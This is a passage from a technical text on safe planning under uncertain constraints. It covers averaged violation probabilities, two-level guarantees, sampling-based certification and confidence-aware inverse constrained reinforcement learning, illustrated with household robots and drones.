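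Limiting only the per-trajectory probability does not discourage a planner from violating a constraint again after the first violation. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) reports this effect in simulations of a wheeled vehicle with random motion. Its method applies one penalty if a trajectory becomes unsafe at any time, whereas the method based on Boole's inequality applies a penalty for every step outside the safe set. Under the single penalty, a vehicle that had strayed into the restricted area continued through it, because from then on the policy minimised only the ordinary cost. Something similar happens on a fixed path under an uncertain constraint. In the hallway where one rule covers every tile, the first tile carries the full 5 per cent risk, and the other 19 add nothing to P(τ). If the owner would mind 20 trespasses more than one, the planner also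 needs a limit on the expected number of violations.

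## Averaging over constraint hypotheses and random dynamics

When the dynamics are random, one policy can produce many different paths, so checking a single path against every hypothesis is no longer enough. The planner has to compute the probability that the policy enters the forbidden set under each hypothesis. Averaging these probabilities over the hypotheses gives the overall probability of breaking the true constraint.

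### The averaged violation probability

Let V_i(π) be the probability, over the random dynamics and any randomness in the policy, that policy π enters C_i at some step of an episode. Since C_i is treated as known, this probability is purely aleatoric. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) bounds it for a single known constraint by requiring a robot to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with a prescribed probability. The paper notes that this requirement is not equivalent to the more common limit on expected total safety cost. That total also depends on how many forbidden steps a violation involves.

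Exactly one hypothesis is true, so the law of total probability gives

P(τ violates C_true) = Σ_i P(C_true = C_i) P(τ enters C_i | C_true = C_i) = Σ_i w_i V_i(π).

The last step replaces the probability that C_i is true by its posterior weight. It also assumes that the trajectories have the same distribution whichever hypothesis is true. The chance constraint on the policy is then

Σ_i w_i V_i(π) ≤ δ,

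and the left-hand side is the averaged violation probability.

Suppose a robot carries laundry through a house where the stairwell is certainly forbidden. The owner may also object to the robot touching a rug (weight 0.08) or using the hall (weight 0.02), but not both. The robot slips into the stairwell in 1 per cent of episodes, touches the rug or enters the stairwell in 20 per cent, and always uses the hall.

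| Hypothesis | w_i | V_i(π) | w_i V_i(π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stairwell is forbidden | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| The stairwell and the rug are forbidden | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 |
| The stairwell and the hall are forbidden | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

The total is 0.045, so the policy meets a limit of 0.05. The stairwell accounts for 0.01, which would remain even if the robot knew the owner's wishes perfectly. The other 0.035 comes from the robot not knowing whether the rug or the hall is forbidden.

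With deterministic dynamics and a fixed path, each V_i is 0 or 1 and the average reduces to the per-trajectory probability P(τ). Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian Chance Constrained Optimization*, study this purely epistemic kind of bound for general optimisation problems and contrast it with the standard chance constraint, whose probability describes random outcomes. Structural engineers average over both kinds of uncertainty. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, first calculate a structure's failure probability for given values of the unknown parameters, then average it over a distribution for those parameters.

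### A constraint drawn once and kept hidden

The averaged probability is also the violation rate in a simulation. Before each episode, the simulator draws hypothesis C_i with probability w_i and hides it from the agent. After the episode, it checks whether the trajectory entered the drawn set. If 450 of 10,000 simulated episodes end in a violation, the estimate is 4.5 per cent, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The hypothesis must stay hidden because a policy that saw it could avoid the forbidden set, and the simulation would then measure the risk of a better-informed agent.

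A common error is to draw a new constraint at every step. On a fixed path, this simulates the product score described earlier, so it can overestimate or underestimate the risk.

Engineers make the same mistake with unknown dynamics. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, show that established prediction methods often treat successive evaluations of one unknown function as independent. In one of their examples, a position x shrinks by 5 per cent at each step and receives an unknown push θ as well as fresh noise:

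x_{k+1} = 0.95 x_k + θ + w_k.

A constant push eventually shifts the position by 20θ, so if θ has standard deviation σ, the push adds a standard deviation of 20σ to the position. If the simulator redraws θ at every step, the pushes largely cancel and add only about 3.2σ. A planner that redraws θ at every step would badly underestimate how far the system might drift, and so how likely it is to cross a boundary.

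*Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Chua, Calandra and colleagues, 2018) describes both procedures for an ensemble of neural networks, each a plausible model of the dynamics. In one, every simulated trajectory switches to a randomly chosen network at each step, and in the other it keeps the same network throughout. Chua and colleagues point out that keeping the network reflects their assumption that the true dynamics do not change, and that it makes the two kinds of uncertainty separable. Keeping one constraint hypothesis throughout each episode has the same benefit, because the simulator can then group episodes by hypothesis and use the violation rate in each group to estimate V_i(π).

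A function drawn from a Gaussian process has values at infinitely many points, so a simulator cannot draw the whole function in advance. Hewing and colleagues instead draw its value only at each state the trajectory reaches, conditioning on the values already drawn. The resulting trajectories have the same distribution as if the whole function had been drawn at the start. The method works equally well for an unknown constraint function, but the computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. An alternative that takes less computation approximates the function by a finite sum of simpler functions with random coefficients, which the simulator can draw once. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) surveys later versions of both approaches.

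A well-known theorem about robust Markov decision processes may make redrawing look harmless. In these processes, an imaginary opponent picks the unknown transition probabilities from a permitted set to hurt the agent. In the static model, the opponent must keep the same choice whenever the agent returns to a state-action pair, while in the dynamic model it can change it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports Garud Iyengar's result that the two models give the same worst-case value if the opponent can choose separately for each state-action pair. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) quotes Iyengar's explanation that he works with the dynamic model because finding the best policy in the static one is NP-hard (roughly, no efficient general method is likely to exist).

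The theorem does not apply to an average over a posterior. It holds because an opponent facing a fixed policy has a most harmful choice and would repeat it even if free to change, whereas averaging involves no opponent. The posterior's hypotheses also link different states, since the rule that forbids one tile may forbid the next.

Redrawing is correct when the unknown quantity actually changes at each step. In *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems*, Priore, Bidram and Oishi (2022) control systems whose parameters vary randomly over time, and they assume that the parameters at different steps are independent. One of their examples is a power network supplied partly by wind. A constraint would vary in a similar way if a gate closed at random moments, but it is better to treat whether the gate is open as part of the state, with a known rule against passing when it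 is closed.

### When the constraint and the dynamics are related

The formula Σ w_i V_i(π) relies on the noise in the dynamics being independent of which constraint is true. This is reasonable if the constraint comes from law or taste, but people often forbid a place because it is dangerous, in which case the noise may depend on the constraint.

Suppose a robot passes an open kitchen door. The floor is slippery with probability 0.2, and the owner has forbidden the kitchen if and only if it is slippery. The robot slides into the kitchen with probability 0.4 if the floor is slippery and 0.1 if it is not. The probability of a violation is therefore 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A planner that assumes sliding is independent of whether the kitchen is forbidden multiplies the overall probability of sliding, 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.16, by the 0.2 probability that the kitchen is forbidden. It gets 0.032,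 which is too low by a factor of 2.5.

If the agent also has to learn the dynamics, it needs a joint posterior. Write θ for the unknown parameters of the dynamics and V_i(π, θ) for the probability that π violates C_i when those parameters are θ. Then

P(τ violates C_true) = Σ_i ∫ V_i(π, θ) p(C_i, θ | D) dθ,

where the data D now include observed transitions as well as the expert's choices. To simulate this, one draws the constraint and the dynamics together at the start of each episode and keeps both until the end.

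If the constraint and θ are independent under the posterior, the formula simplifies to Σ_i w_i V̄_i(π), where V̄_i(π) is the average of V_i(π, θ) over θ. Evaluating V_i at the average θ, rather than averaging V_i over θ, can give a very different answer. Li and colleagues consider a structure that fails when the load exceeds its resistance. With their central values for the means and standard deviations of the load and the resistance, the failure probability is 0.27 per cent. When each of those four parameters is uncertain, with a standard deviation equal to 20 per cent of its mean, the average failure probability is 2.2 per cent.

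Even if a rule and the dynamics are independent under the prior, demonstrations can correlate them, just as they can correlate two rules. If an expert detours around the kitchen, either a ban or a slippery floor would explain it, and a planner that ignores the resulting negative correlation will tend to overestimate the risk. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) keeps a posterior over both transition and cost parameters and updates it as the agent acts. It applies a risk measure to the posterior at each stage, which can be more cautious than a plain average.

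The distribution of trajectories also depends on the true constraint if the agent can learn about it during the episode, for example because the owner shouts when the robot approaches a forbidden room. The average is still correct as long as V_i(π) is the violation probability in a world where C_i is true and the owner reacts accordingly.

### Two policies with the same average

Consider two policies that an agent could repeat for 100 episodes. Policy A works beside a zone known to be forbidden and accidentally enters it in 5 per cent of episodes. It avoids all areas whose status is uncertain, so V_i(A) = 0.05 under every hypothesis. Policy B never enters that zone, but in every episode it crosses a strip that is forbidden with posterior probability 0.05. So V_i(B) is 1 under hypotheses with a total weight of 0.05 and 0 under the rest. Averaged over the hypotheses, both policies have a violation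 probability of 0.05.

For a given hypothesis the episodes are independent, so the probability of at least one violation in n episodes is

Σ_i w_i [1 − (1 − V_i(π))^n].

| Over 100 episodes | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one violation | 99.4% | 5% |
| Expected number of violations | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 2.2 | 21.8 |
| Probability that the next episode has a violation, after one has occurred | 5% | 100% |
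| Expected number if the policy stops after its first violation | 0.994 | 0.05 |

Many policies fall between the two. If an agent crosses a strip in 10 per cent of episodes, and the strip is forbidden with probability 0.5, the average violation probability is again 5 per cent per episode. The probability of at least one violation in 100 episodes is about 50 per cent.

Howard (1988), in *Uncertainty about Probability*, explains why the average for one episode cannot distinguish such policies. He considers trials that share an uncertain probability of failure and whose order carries no information. The probability of a given number of failures in n trials depends on the first n moments of that uncertain probability, which here are the averages of V, V², ..., V^n. Policies A and B have the same average V, but the average of V², which is the probability that two given episodes both contain a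 violation, is 0.0025 for A and 0.05 for B. Howard's example is a group of nuclear plants, each thought unlikely to fail, where the failure of one can considerably raise the probability that another will fail.

The last row of the table assumes that somebody notices the first violation and then stops the policy. For B, this reduces the expected number of violations from 5 to 0.05. If the strip is allowed, nobody stops the agent, so it loses no work. Stopping A also prevents violations, but only because the agent stops working after about 20 episodes on average. The violation gives it no new information, since it already knew the rule and the risk. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same contrast between a fixed hazard, which an agent can avoid completely once it has learned where the hazard is, and actions that can turn out badly even if the agent fully understands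 its environment.

When the unknown stays fixed, the total loss from not knowing it can therefore be limited. *Safe Posterior Sampling for Constrained MDPs with Bounded Constraint Violation* (2023) proves such a result for transition probabilities that are unknown but the same in every episode. Its constraint is a limit on expected cost, and its algorithm keeps the accumulated excess over that limit below a constant that does not depend on the number of episodes.

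All this depends on feedback. If the owner has a 0.1 probability of noticing each violation, the expected number of violations under B before somebody stops it rises from 0.05 to about 0.5. If nobody ever notices, it is 5, as before. Silence is also weaker evidence when the owner can miss violations. With a 0.1 probability of noticing, ten crossings without a complaint reduce the probability that the strip is forbidden only from 5 to 1.8 per cent, whereas a single such crossing would settle the question if the owner noticed every violation.

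### The case for a single number

Suppose the agent will act only once. The argument for judging a policy by its averaged violation probability assumes that posterior weights and transition probabilities are both genuine probabilities. If they are, probability theory determines how to combine them, and the result is Σ w_i V_i(π). The argument also assumes that only the violation itself matters. For example, a robot that enters a forbidden room does the same harm whether it slipped or misunderstood the rule. Finally, the argument assumes that no more information will arrive before the agent acts and that no later decision depends on the outcome.

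If all of this holds, A and B both have a 0.05 probability of a violation and a 0.95 probability of none, so there is no safety reason to prefer one over the other. Howard reaches the same conclusion for any single uncertain event, arguing that a consistent decision maker must use the mean of the uncertain probability rather than the median, which some had suggested. The median of V_i(B) is 0, so a planner that used it would treat B as perfectly safe.

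Extra detail about uncertainty is useful only if it could change the decision. *When Is Uncertainty About Uncertainty Worth Characterizing?* objects on this basis to official guidance that urges risk analysts to report how uncertain they are about their probabilities, arguing that such reports often have zero value of information. *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* also warns that separating aleatory from epistemic uncertainty may lead readers to misinterpret the upper and lower bounds on the estimated probabilities.

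The boundary between the two kinds also depends partly on the modeller. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, classify an uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller thinks more data or a better model could reduce it, and as aleatory if not. By this definition, a robot's slipping may be aleatory until a friction sensor becomes available. For a single episode, the averaged probability is the same under either label.

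The argument is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some engineers reject the first premise and describe what they do not know with intervals instead of probabilities. In the load and resistance example, Li and colleagues give each parameter a plausible range and find that the failure probability lies between 0.005 and 2.8 per cent, an interval they consider too wide to be meaningful. The more serious difficulty for a deployed agent is that it usually acts more than once.

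### What one number hides

The averaged probability for one episode does not show whether failures will repeat, whether every copy of the agent will share them, or whether the agent can learn from the first one. The example of A and B illustrates repetition and learning. A company with 1,000 robots that have all inferred its rules from the same demonstrations illustrates shared failures. If all the robots follow policy A for one day, the number that slip into the forbidden zone will usually be close to 50. If they all follow policy B, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 will break the rule that day.

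In this case, stopping after the first violation is too late, because the other 999 happen at about the same time. Sending out one robot first would restore B's advantage. The risk also spreads out if each robot works for a different household with its own independent rule. About 50 households would then have an unwelcome robot in every episode until they complained. Reliability engineers face a similar question about the parts of a machine. *Uncertainty analysis in fault tree models with dependent basic events* distinguishes dependence between failures from dependence between the estimates of their probabilities.

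Another problem arises when the agent will receive information before it acts. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) objects that a chance constraint averages over all the beliefs the agent might come to hold, ignoring how the risk is distributed among them. Suppose a robot will see a "no entry" sign in front of the strip exactly when the strip is forbidden, which has probability 0.05. If the robot reads the sign and crosses regardless, its policy has an average violation probability of 0.05 and passes the test, even though the robot knows it is breaking the rule whenever it does so. The paper proposes imposing the condition on the beliefs themselves. A weaker remedy, which it attributes to earlier work, is to enforce the chance constraint again from each belief the agent may reach before the end.

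Li and colleagues recommend that engineers report the whole distribution of the failure probability, because the mean combines the two kinds of uncertainty and makes the effect of missing knowledge hard to see. A planner would do this by keeping the pairs (w_i, V_i(π)), which it already needs if it computes the average exactly. Some systems keep two numbers. *SEVI* (2026), a method for robots that learn in the real world, replaces a proposed action with a recovery action if either the predicted risk or the epistemic uncertainty exceeds its threshold. Such a rule could distinguish B from A, since only B's risk is uncertain.

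B is still a much better policy than A for 100 episodes if violations are easy to notice and one violation does little damage. If violations go unnoticed, or if a thousand copies act at once, the owner may well prefer A because its failures are steady and predictable.

### Treating the whole deployment as one episode

Defenders of the single number can reply that the objections come from choosing too short an episode. If the agent will run 100 times, those runs can be treated as one long episode, with the limit applied to the probability of at least one violation during it. Policy A then has an averaged violation probability of 99.4 per cent and fails, while B has 5 per cent and passes. For a fleet, the long episode includes the runs of every copy. Choosing a policy for the whole deployment is a single decision, so the earlier argument still applies.

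This works, but the planner must know in advance how long the deployment will last. To keep the probability of any slip below 5 per cent, an agent's chance of slipping in each episode can be at most 0.051 per cent over 100 episodes, 0.0005 per cent over 10,000 episodes, and 0.00005 per cent for 1,000 robots with 100 episodes each. If the deployment has no fixed end and the risk of slipping in each episode never falls below some positive level, no limit under 100 per cent on the probability of any slip can be met.

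The planning problem also becomes harder. A good policy for the whole deployment should react to complaints, so it needs memory across episodes and a model of how often people notice violations. Iyengar similarly warns that a policy that always responds to a state in the same way may not be the best one against an opponent who must keep the same choice.

Even then, the new number for B is 5 per cent whether the agent stops after the first violation or commits all 100. A limit on a single trajectory has the same shortcoming. An owner who cares how many violations occur therefore also needs a limit on their expected number.

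Finally, a single δ has to cover both random slips and ignorance of the true constraints. Suppose the owner will accept a slip in 0.5 per cent of episodes. Over 100 episodes the probability of at least one slip is 39 per cent, so δ has to be about 0.4 to permit the policy. But the same δ also permits a policy that crosses a strip in every episode when the strip has a 39 per cent chance of being forbidden. An owner who would tolerate the slips but not that gamble needs a separate limit for each, which a two-level guarantee provides.

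## Bounding the risk for most constraint hypotheses

A two-level guarantee sets separate limits on random slips and on ignorance of the constraint. One level, ε, is the highest violation probability that the owner will accept from the dynamics and the policy alone. The other, η, is the total posterior weight of the hypotheses under which the policy may exceed ε. If V_C(π) is the violation probability under the true constraint, the requirement is

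P( V_C(π) ≤ ε | D ) = Σ_i w_i 1[V_i(π) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − η.

Setting ε = 0.5 per cent and η = 1 per cent suits the owner who accepts a slip in 0.5 per cent of episodes but not a 39 per cent chance that the robot's regular route is off limits. The policy that occasionally slips satisfies the chance constraint, because its V_i is 0.5 per cent under every hypothesis. The policy that crosses the strip fails, because its V_i is 100 per cent under hypotheses with a total weight of 39 per cent.

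For a fixed path under deterministic dynamics, every V_i is 0 or 1, so for any ε below 1 the requirement reduces to P(τ) ≤ η. If η is 0, the policy must keep V_i ≤ ε under every hypothesis with positive weight.

### Relation to the averaged violation probability

Let q be the total weight of the hypotheses under which V_i(π) exceeds ε. These hypotheses alone contribute at least εq to the average, so

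Σ_i w_i V_i(π) ≥ εq.

This is Markov's inequality. If the average is at most εη, then q is at most η and the two-level guarantee holds. For the converse, suppose that q ≤ η. Then V_i is at most 1 on a weight of q and at most ε on the rest, which gives

Σ_i w_i V_i(π) ≤ q + (1 − q)ε ≤ η + (1 − η)ε.

With ε = 1 per cent and η = 5 per cent, a policy meets the guarantee if its average V_i is at most 0.05 per cent, and any policy that meets the guarantee has an average of at most 5.95 per cent. Between these figures, the average does not determine whether the guarantee holds. A policy that breaks the constraint in 1.1 per cent of episodes under hypotheses with a total weight of 6 per cent, and never under the rest, fails with an average of 0.066 per cent. A policy that always breaks the constraint under hypotheses with a total weight of 5 per cent, and in 1 per cent of episodes under the rest,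 passes with an average of 5.95 per cent, about 90 times as high.

Most owners would prefer the policy that fails. The guarantee gives the wrong result here because it depends on how many hypotheses exceed ε but not on how far they exceed it. An owner can correct this by also limiting the average risk, or by imposing several pairs of levels at once.

For example, the laundry robot described earlier has a violation probability of 1 per cent if only the stairwell is forbidden (weight 0.90), 20 per cent if the rug is forbidden too (0.08) and 100 per cent if the hall is forbidden (0.02).

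| Permitted violation probability ε | Hypotheses that exceed it | Smallest η the policy can meet |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | All three | 100% |
| From 1% to just under 20% | Rug and hall | 10% |
| From 20% to just under 100% | Hall | 2% |

For any policy, the area under the curve of the smallest η against ε equals the averaged violation probability. In this example, the area is 0.01 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.02 = 0.045. A limit δ on the average therefore limits the area under the curve, while a two-level guarantee requires the curve to pass on or below one chosen point.

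### Choosing the levels

Policies A and B from the previous section have the same average violation rate, 5 per cent. A breaks the constraint in 5 per cent of episodes under every hypothesis, and B breaks it in every episode under hypotheses with a total weight of 5 per cent.

| Levels | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1%, η = 5% | Rejected | Accepted |
| ε = 6%, η = 1% | Accepted | Rejected |

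When ε is 1 per cent and η is 5 per cent, A fails because it exceeds ε under every hypothesis, while B passes because it exceeds ε only under hypotheses with a total weight of 5 per cent. When ε is 6 per cent and η is 1 per cent, A passes because it stays within ε under every hypothesis, but B fails because it still exceeds ε on a weight of 5 per cent. Neither pair of levels is stricter overall. Whoever chooses the levels decides whether the agent may run a small risk of violation under every hypothesis or a large risk under a few unlikely ones.

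The guarantee also depends on which uncertainties the modeller treats as fixed, whereas the average violation probability per episode does not. Suppose a floor has an 8 per cent chance of being slippery. On a slippery floor the robot slides into a forbidden area in 10 per cent of episodes, and on a dry one it never does, so the average is 0.8 per cent. If the floor's condition changes independently from day to day, each episode has a violation probability of 0.8 per cent, and the policy passes at ε = 1 per cent and η = 5 per cent. If the floor never changes but the robot does not know its condition, the violation probability is 10 per cent with posterior probability 8 per cent, and the policy fails. A sensible convention is for η to cover what stays the same throughout the deployment and ε to cover what varies between episodes.

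### Credible sets and uncertain model parameters

Research on Markov decision processes with unknown transition probabilities uses the same structure. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes Delage and Mannor's percentile criterion, which selects the policy with the largest y such that, with posterior probability at least 1 − η, the policy's expected return is at least y. If an episode earns 1 when it contains no violation and 0 otherwise, the expected return is 1 − V_C(π), so maximizing y gives the smallest ε that any policy can achieve at the chosen η.

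*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to optimising the value at risk, a quantile that banks use to measure possible losses. Finding the best policy is NP-hard for general uncertainty about the transitions. According to the survey, it stays NP-hard when only the rewards are uncertain, which is closer to the case of an unknown constraint. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) therefore looks for the best policy against the worst transition function in a plausible set. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves a two-level bound for an agent that is still learning its environment, but the inner limit applies to expected cost, not the probability of a violation.

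A set of plausible hypotheses also gives a simple way to enforce the guarantee. Chen, Ma and Ji (2023), in *Data-driven Approximation of Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints using Bayesian Credible Intervals*, study chance constraints in which the condition is known but the distribution of the random quantity is not. For example, Standard Oil might know its capacity but not how much winters vary. They compute a posterior for the distribution's parameters and choose a credible set, which contains the true parameters with posterior probability 1 − α. They require the chance constraint to hold at level ε for every member of the set. The decision therefore has posterior probability at least 1 − α of satisfying the chance constraint under the true distribution.

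For constraint hypotheses, the planner would choose a set of hypotheses with total weight at least 1 − η and require V_i(π) ≤ ε for each of them. Every resulting policy has the two-level guarantee, but the planner can miss good policies if it fixes the set too early. With 100 corridors of which exactly one is off limits, and η = 5 per cent, the planner can drop five hypotheses, and the robot may then use only the five corridors they forbid. The guarantee itself allows any five corridors, so if the robot has an errand in corridor 37, the planner needs to drop the hypothesis that corridor 37 is off limits.

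Credible sets also become harder to build as the number of unknown parameters grows. When the posterior has no convenient formula, Chen and colleagues approximate it by a normal distribution and take all parameter values within a fixed number of standard deviations of its peak. For α = 5 per cent they use 1.96 standard deviations, which is correct for one parameter. With two parameters, the set within that distance contains only 85 per cent of the distribution, and with ten it contains about 5 per cent. A planner with several unknown parameters therefore needs a larger set and must be more cautious.

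### Checking a fixed policy by sampling

If the list of hypotheses is short, a planner can check the guarantee by adding up the weights of those under which the policy exceeds ε. If the list is too long, it can draw hypotheses independently at random from the posterior and test the policy against each one. If the policy exceeds ε under hypotheses with a total weight of more than 5 per cent, it passes each test with probability below 0.95, and passes 90 out of 90 with probability below 0.95^90 ≈ 0.0099. So if the policy passes all 90 tests, the planner has 99 per cent confidence that the guarantee holds with η = 5 per cent.

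This confidence is a third probability, separate from ε and η, and it concerns only the luck of the draw. For a confidence of 1 − β, the required number of draws is

M ≥ ln β / ln(1 − η).

Reducing η from 5 to 1 per cent raises the number of draws required from 90 to 459. Keeping η at 5 per cent and raising the confidence from 99 to 99.9999 per cent raises the number only from 90 to 270, because it depends on the logarithm of β. *From Global to Local* (2026), which uses sampled constraints to verify whether a system will reach a target safely, recommends a very small β for the same reason.

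The planner can also allow for some failures. Allowing one raises the number of draws needed to 130, again for η = 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, and the planner must set this limit before testing. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If a designer tests ten unsafe policies, each on 90 fresh draws, the probability that at least one passes can be nearly 10 per cent. The draws must also be independent. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a common way to sample from a complicated posterior, produces correlated draws, so 90 of them provide less evidence than 90 independent ones.

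Under random dynamics, the planner may also have to estimate each V_i(π) by simulation. Suppose it requires 906 simulated episodes without a violation for each of the 90 hypotheses. By the union bound, the probability that any hypothesis with V_i above 1 per cent passes the test is then at most 1 per cent, so the overall confidence is at least 98 per cent. If the dynamics are the same under every hypothesis, the planner can simulate 906 trajectories once and check each of them against all 90 forbidden sets, instead of simulating 81,540 episodes. The union bound still holds when the tests share data. The test is strict enough that a policy with a true violation probability of 0.5 per cent would almost certainly fail it.

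### Policies optimised on the same samples

The argument for 90 draws assumes that the policy was fixed before the draws. Suppose an inspection robot earns a reward for every corridor it visits. Its planner draws 90 hypotheses about which of 100 corridors is forbidden, then lets the robot visit every corridor that none of them forbids. Some draws repeat, so they typically rule out about 60 corridors and leave 40. The resulting policy passes all 90 tests but breaks the true constraint with posterior probability 40 per cent. Even if all the draws were different, the risk would be 10 per cent, so a policy chosen this way can never satisfy η = 5 per cent.

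Control engineers call optimisation over sampled constraints the scenario approach. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, list it among the main sources of statistical guarantees for systems without a reliable model. If the problem is convex and the optimiser can adjust d numbers, the standard theorem requires enough samples M that

Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (M choose i) η^i (1 − η)^{M−i} ≤ β.

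For η = 5 per cent and 99 per cent confidence, this gives 90 samples for d = 1, 130 for d = 2 and 371 for d = 10. A car that adjusts only its speed has d = 1 and needs no more samples than a fixed policy. Its planner draws 90 possible speed limits and drives at the lowest, so a single sample determines the decision. When the planner adjusts more numbers, more samples can affect the decision, and the optimiser can more easily find one that satisfies the sampled constraints but violates others.

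A policy represented by a neural network has far too many parameters for this formula, and its optimisation problem is not convex. *Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) uses a theory that measures complexity after the decision is made, as the size of the smallest group of samples that would have led to the same decision. The bound on the risk grows with this number and requires no separate test data. For the car, the complexity is 1, and 90 samples give a bound of 9.5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. For the inspection robot, it is the number of different hypotheses drawn. If that number is 60, the bound is about 82 per cent, so passing all 90 tests gives very little assurance about the risk.

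The usual alternative is to test the finished policy on new samples. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) trains a robot's policy on one set of scenarios and checks it on others. If the check finds a failure, the method adds it to the training set, adjusts the policy and restarts the verification from scratch, so the guarantee applies only to the final policy. When scenarios are real-world observations that are hard to collect, there is good reason not to set some aside for testing. When they are draws from a posterior, another 90 usually take little compute, and a fresh test is simpler and gives a tighter bound.

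### Certified policies for new environments

*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) applies these ideas to environments that the agent knows only from experience. In one example, a drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the wind changes the transition probabilities from one flight to the next. Both the distribution of wind conditions and the transition probabilities in each condition are unknown.

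They train a policy on half of the sampled environments and keep the other half for verification. In each verification environment, they estimate the transition probabilities from up to a million trajectories and compute intervals that contain all the true values with probability at least 99.99 per cent. The policy's worst performance within those intervals is then a lower bound on its real performance there. With 300 environments, the chance that at least one of these bounds is wrong could be as high as 3 per cent, so a proof that required every bound to be right could not reach 99 per cent overall confidence. The theorem instead allows for a few wrong bounds and counts them as possible failures.

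The drone's policy had a certified success probability of at least 0.71 in each of 300 verification environments. From this, Schnitzer and colleagues conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the probability would fall below 0.71 in at most 2.7 per cent of new environments. In a test on 1,000 new environments, it fell below 0.71 in 0.3 per cent. Across all six test problems, the observed share was between 0.2 and 0.5 per cent. The bound was 2.7 per cent for five of them and 5.5 per cent for the sixth, which had only 150 verification environments. Much of the gap is unavoidable, because even with perfect knowledge of each environment, 300 successes would support a bound no lower than 1.5 per cent.

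The interval method treats each transition probability separately, although one parameter, such as the wind, may affect many of them. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) obtains much tighter estimates by placing the uncertainty on the shared parameters instead.

A further successor needs no model of the environment. In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) sample tasks that may differ in their dynamics, rewards or goals, and run a finished policy repeatedly in each. They compute a lower confidence bound on performance in each task and count how many bounds fall below the required level. Their theorem uses that count to limit the share of new tasks in which the policy would underperform. They tested the method on a grid world, two simulated walking robots and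 a navigation problem, and the certified figures were valid in every case when compared with estimates from ten million trajectories per environment. On two grid worlds, the figures were also tighter than those from the interval method, especially on the larger grid.

Schnitzer and colleagues contrast this two-level guarantee with one for the next episode alone, which corresponds to the averaged violation probability. They recommend the next-episode guarantee when a single failure is unacceptable, as in some medical decisions, and the two-level guarantee when a policy will run in the same environment for a long time. Their example of the latter is a robot in a new warehouse, where an occasional slip matters less than persistently poor performance.

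All these certificates use samples from a real population of environments, so η is the share of that population in which the policy falls short. A check on draws from a posterior gives the share of the agent's beliefs in which the policy falls short, so any mistake in the prior or the model of the expert affects the result. Sometimes a company can sample the real population. If it knows the rules of 90 randomly chosen households and its robot keeps to ε in all of them, it has 99 per cent confidence that the robot would exceed ε in at most 5 per cent of similar households. This doesn't require a posterior, but it doesn't identify the households where the robot would exceed ε.

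### Confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning

The methods so far give a guarantee for a policy, while Subramanian and colleagues want one for the inferred constraint. Their method, confidence-aware inverse constrained reinforcement learning (CA-ICRL), takes expert trajectories and a confidence level λ, which corresponds to 1 − η. It aims to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with probability λ or more.

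The method treats each trajectory τ as having an unknown feasibility φ(τ) between 0 and 1, such as the fraction of people who would judge it safe. A Beta distribution with parameters α_1 and α_2 represents the uncertainty about φ(τ). One can think of α_1 − 1 and α_2 − 1 as the amounts of evidence for and against the trajectory being feasible. A neural network compares τ with every expert trajectory, and each comparison adds a value between 0 and 1 to both amounts.

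CA-ICRL then uses φ*(τ), the 1 − λ quantile of the Beta distribution, as the constraint, so the true feasibility is at least φ*(τ) with probability λ. If λ is 90 per cent and the evidence is 9 in favour of a trajectory and 0 against, the mean feasibility is 0.91 but the quantile is only 0.79. With 99 in favour, the mean is 0.99 and the quantile is 0.98. The constraint is therefore strict when there is little evidence and loosens as more arrives.

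Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint, as in other inverse constrained reinforcement learning methods. Here φ* both limits the policy and replaces the indicator for permitted trajectories in the maximum-entropy likelihood.

The same procedure tests whether there are enough demonstrations. The user states the reward that the policy should achieve. If the best policy under the λ-level constraint falls short, the user collects more demonstrations and repeats the training. This works if the shortfall comes from excessive caution, but no number of demonstrations will help if the true constraint rules out the desired reward. The user stops collecting demonstrations once the policy reaches that reward, which is more likely when the inferred constraint is too loose. This would be harmless if the posterior were correct, but not if it is approximate.

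*Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) proposes a related test for unknown rewards. The robot computes a high-confidence bound on how far its policy falls short of the best one, or on how much it improves on a baseline, and stops asking for demonstrations once the bound is good enough. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* gives a way to select further demonstrations, by choosing start and goal positions so that the expert's route should pass through regions where the constraint is most uncertain.

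### Experiments with CA-ICRL

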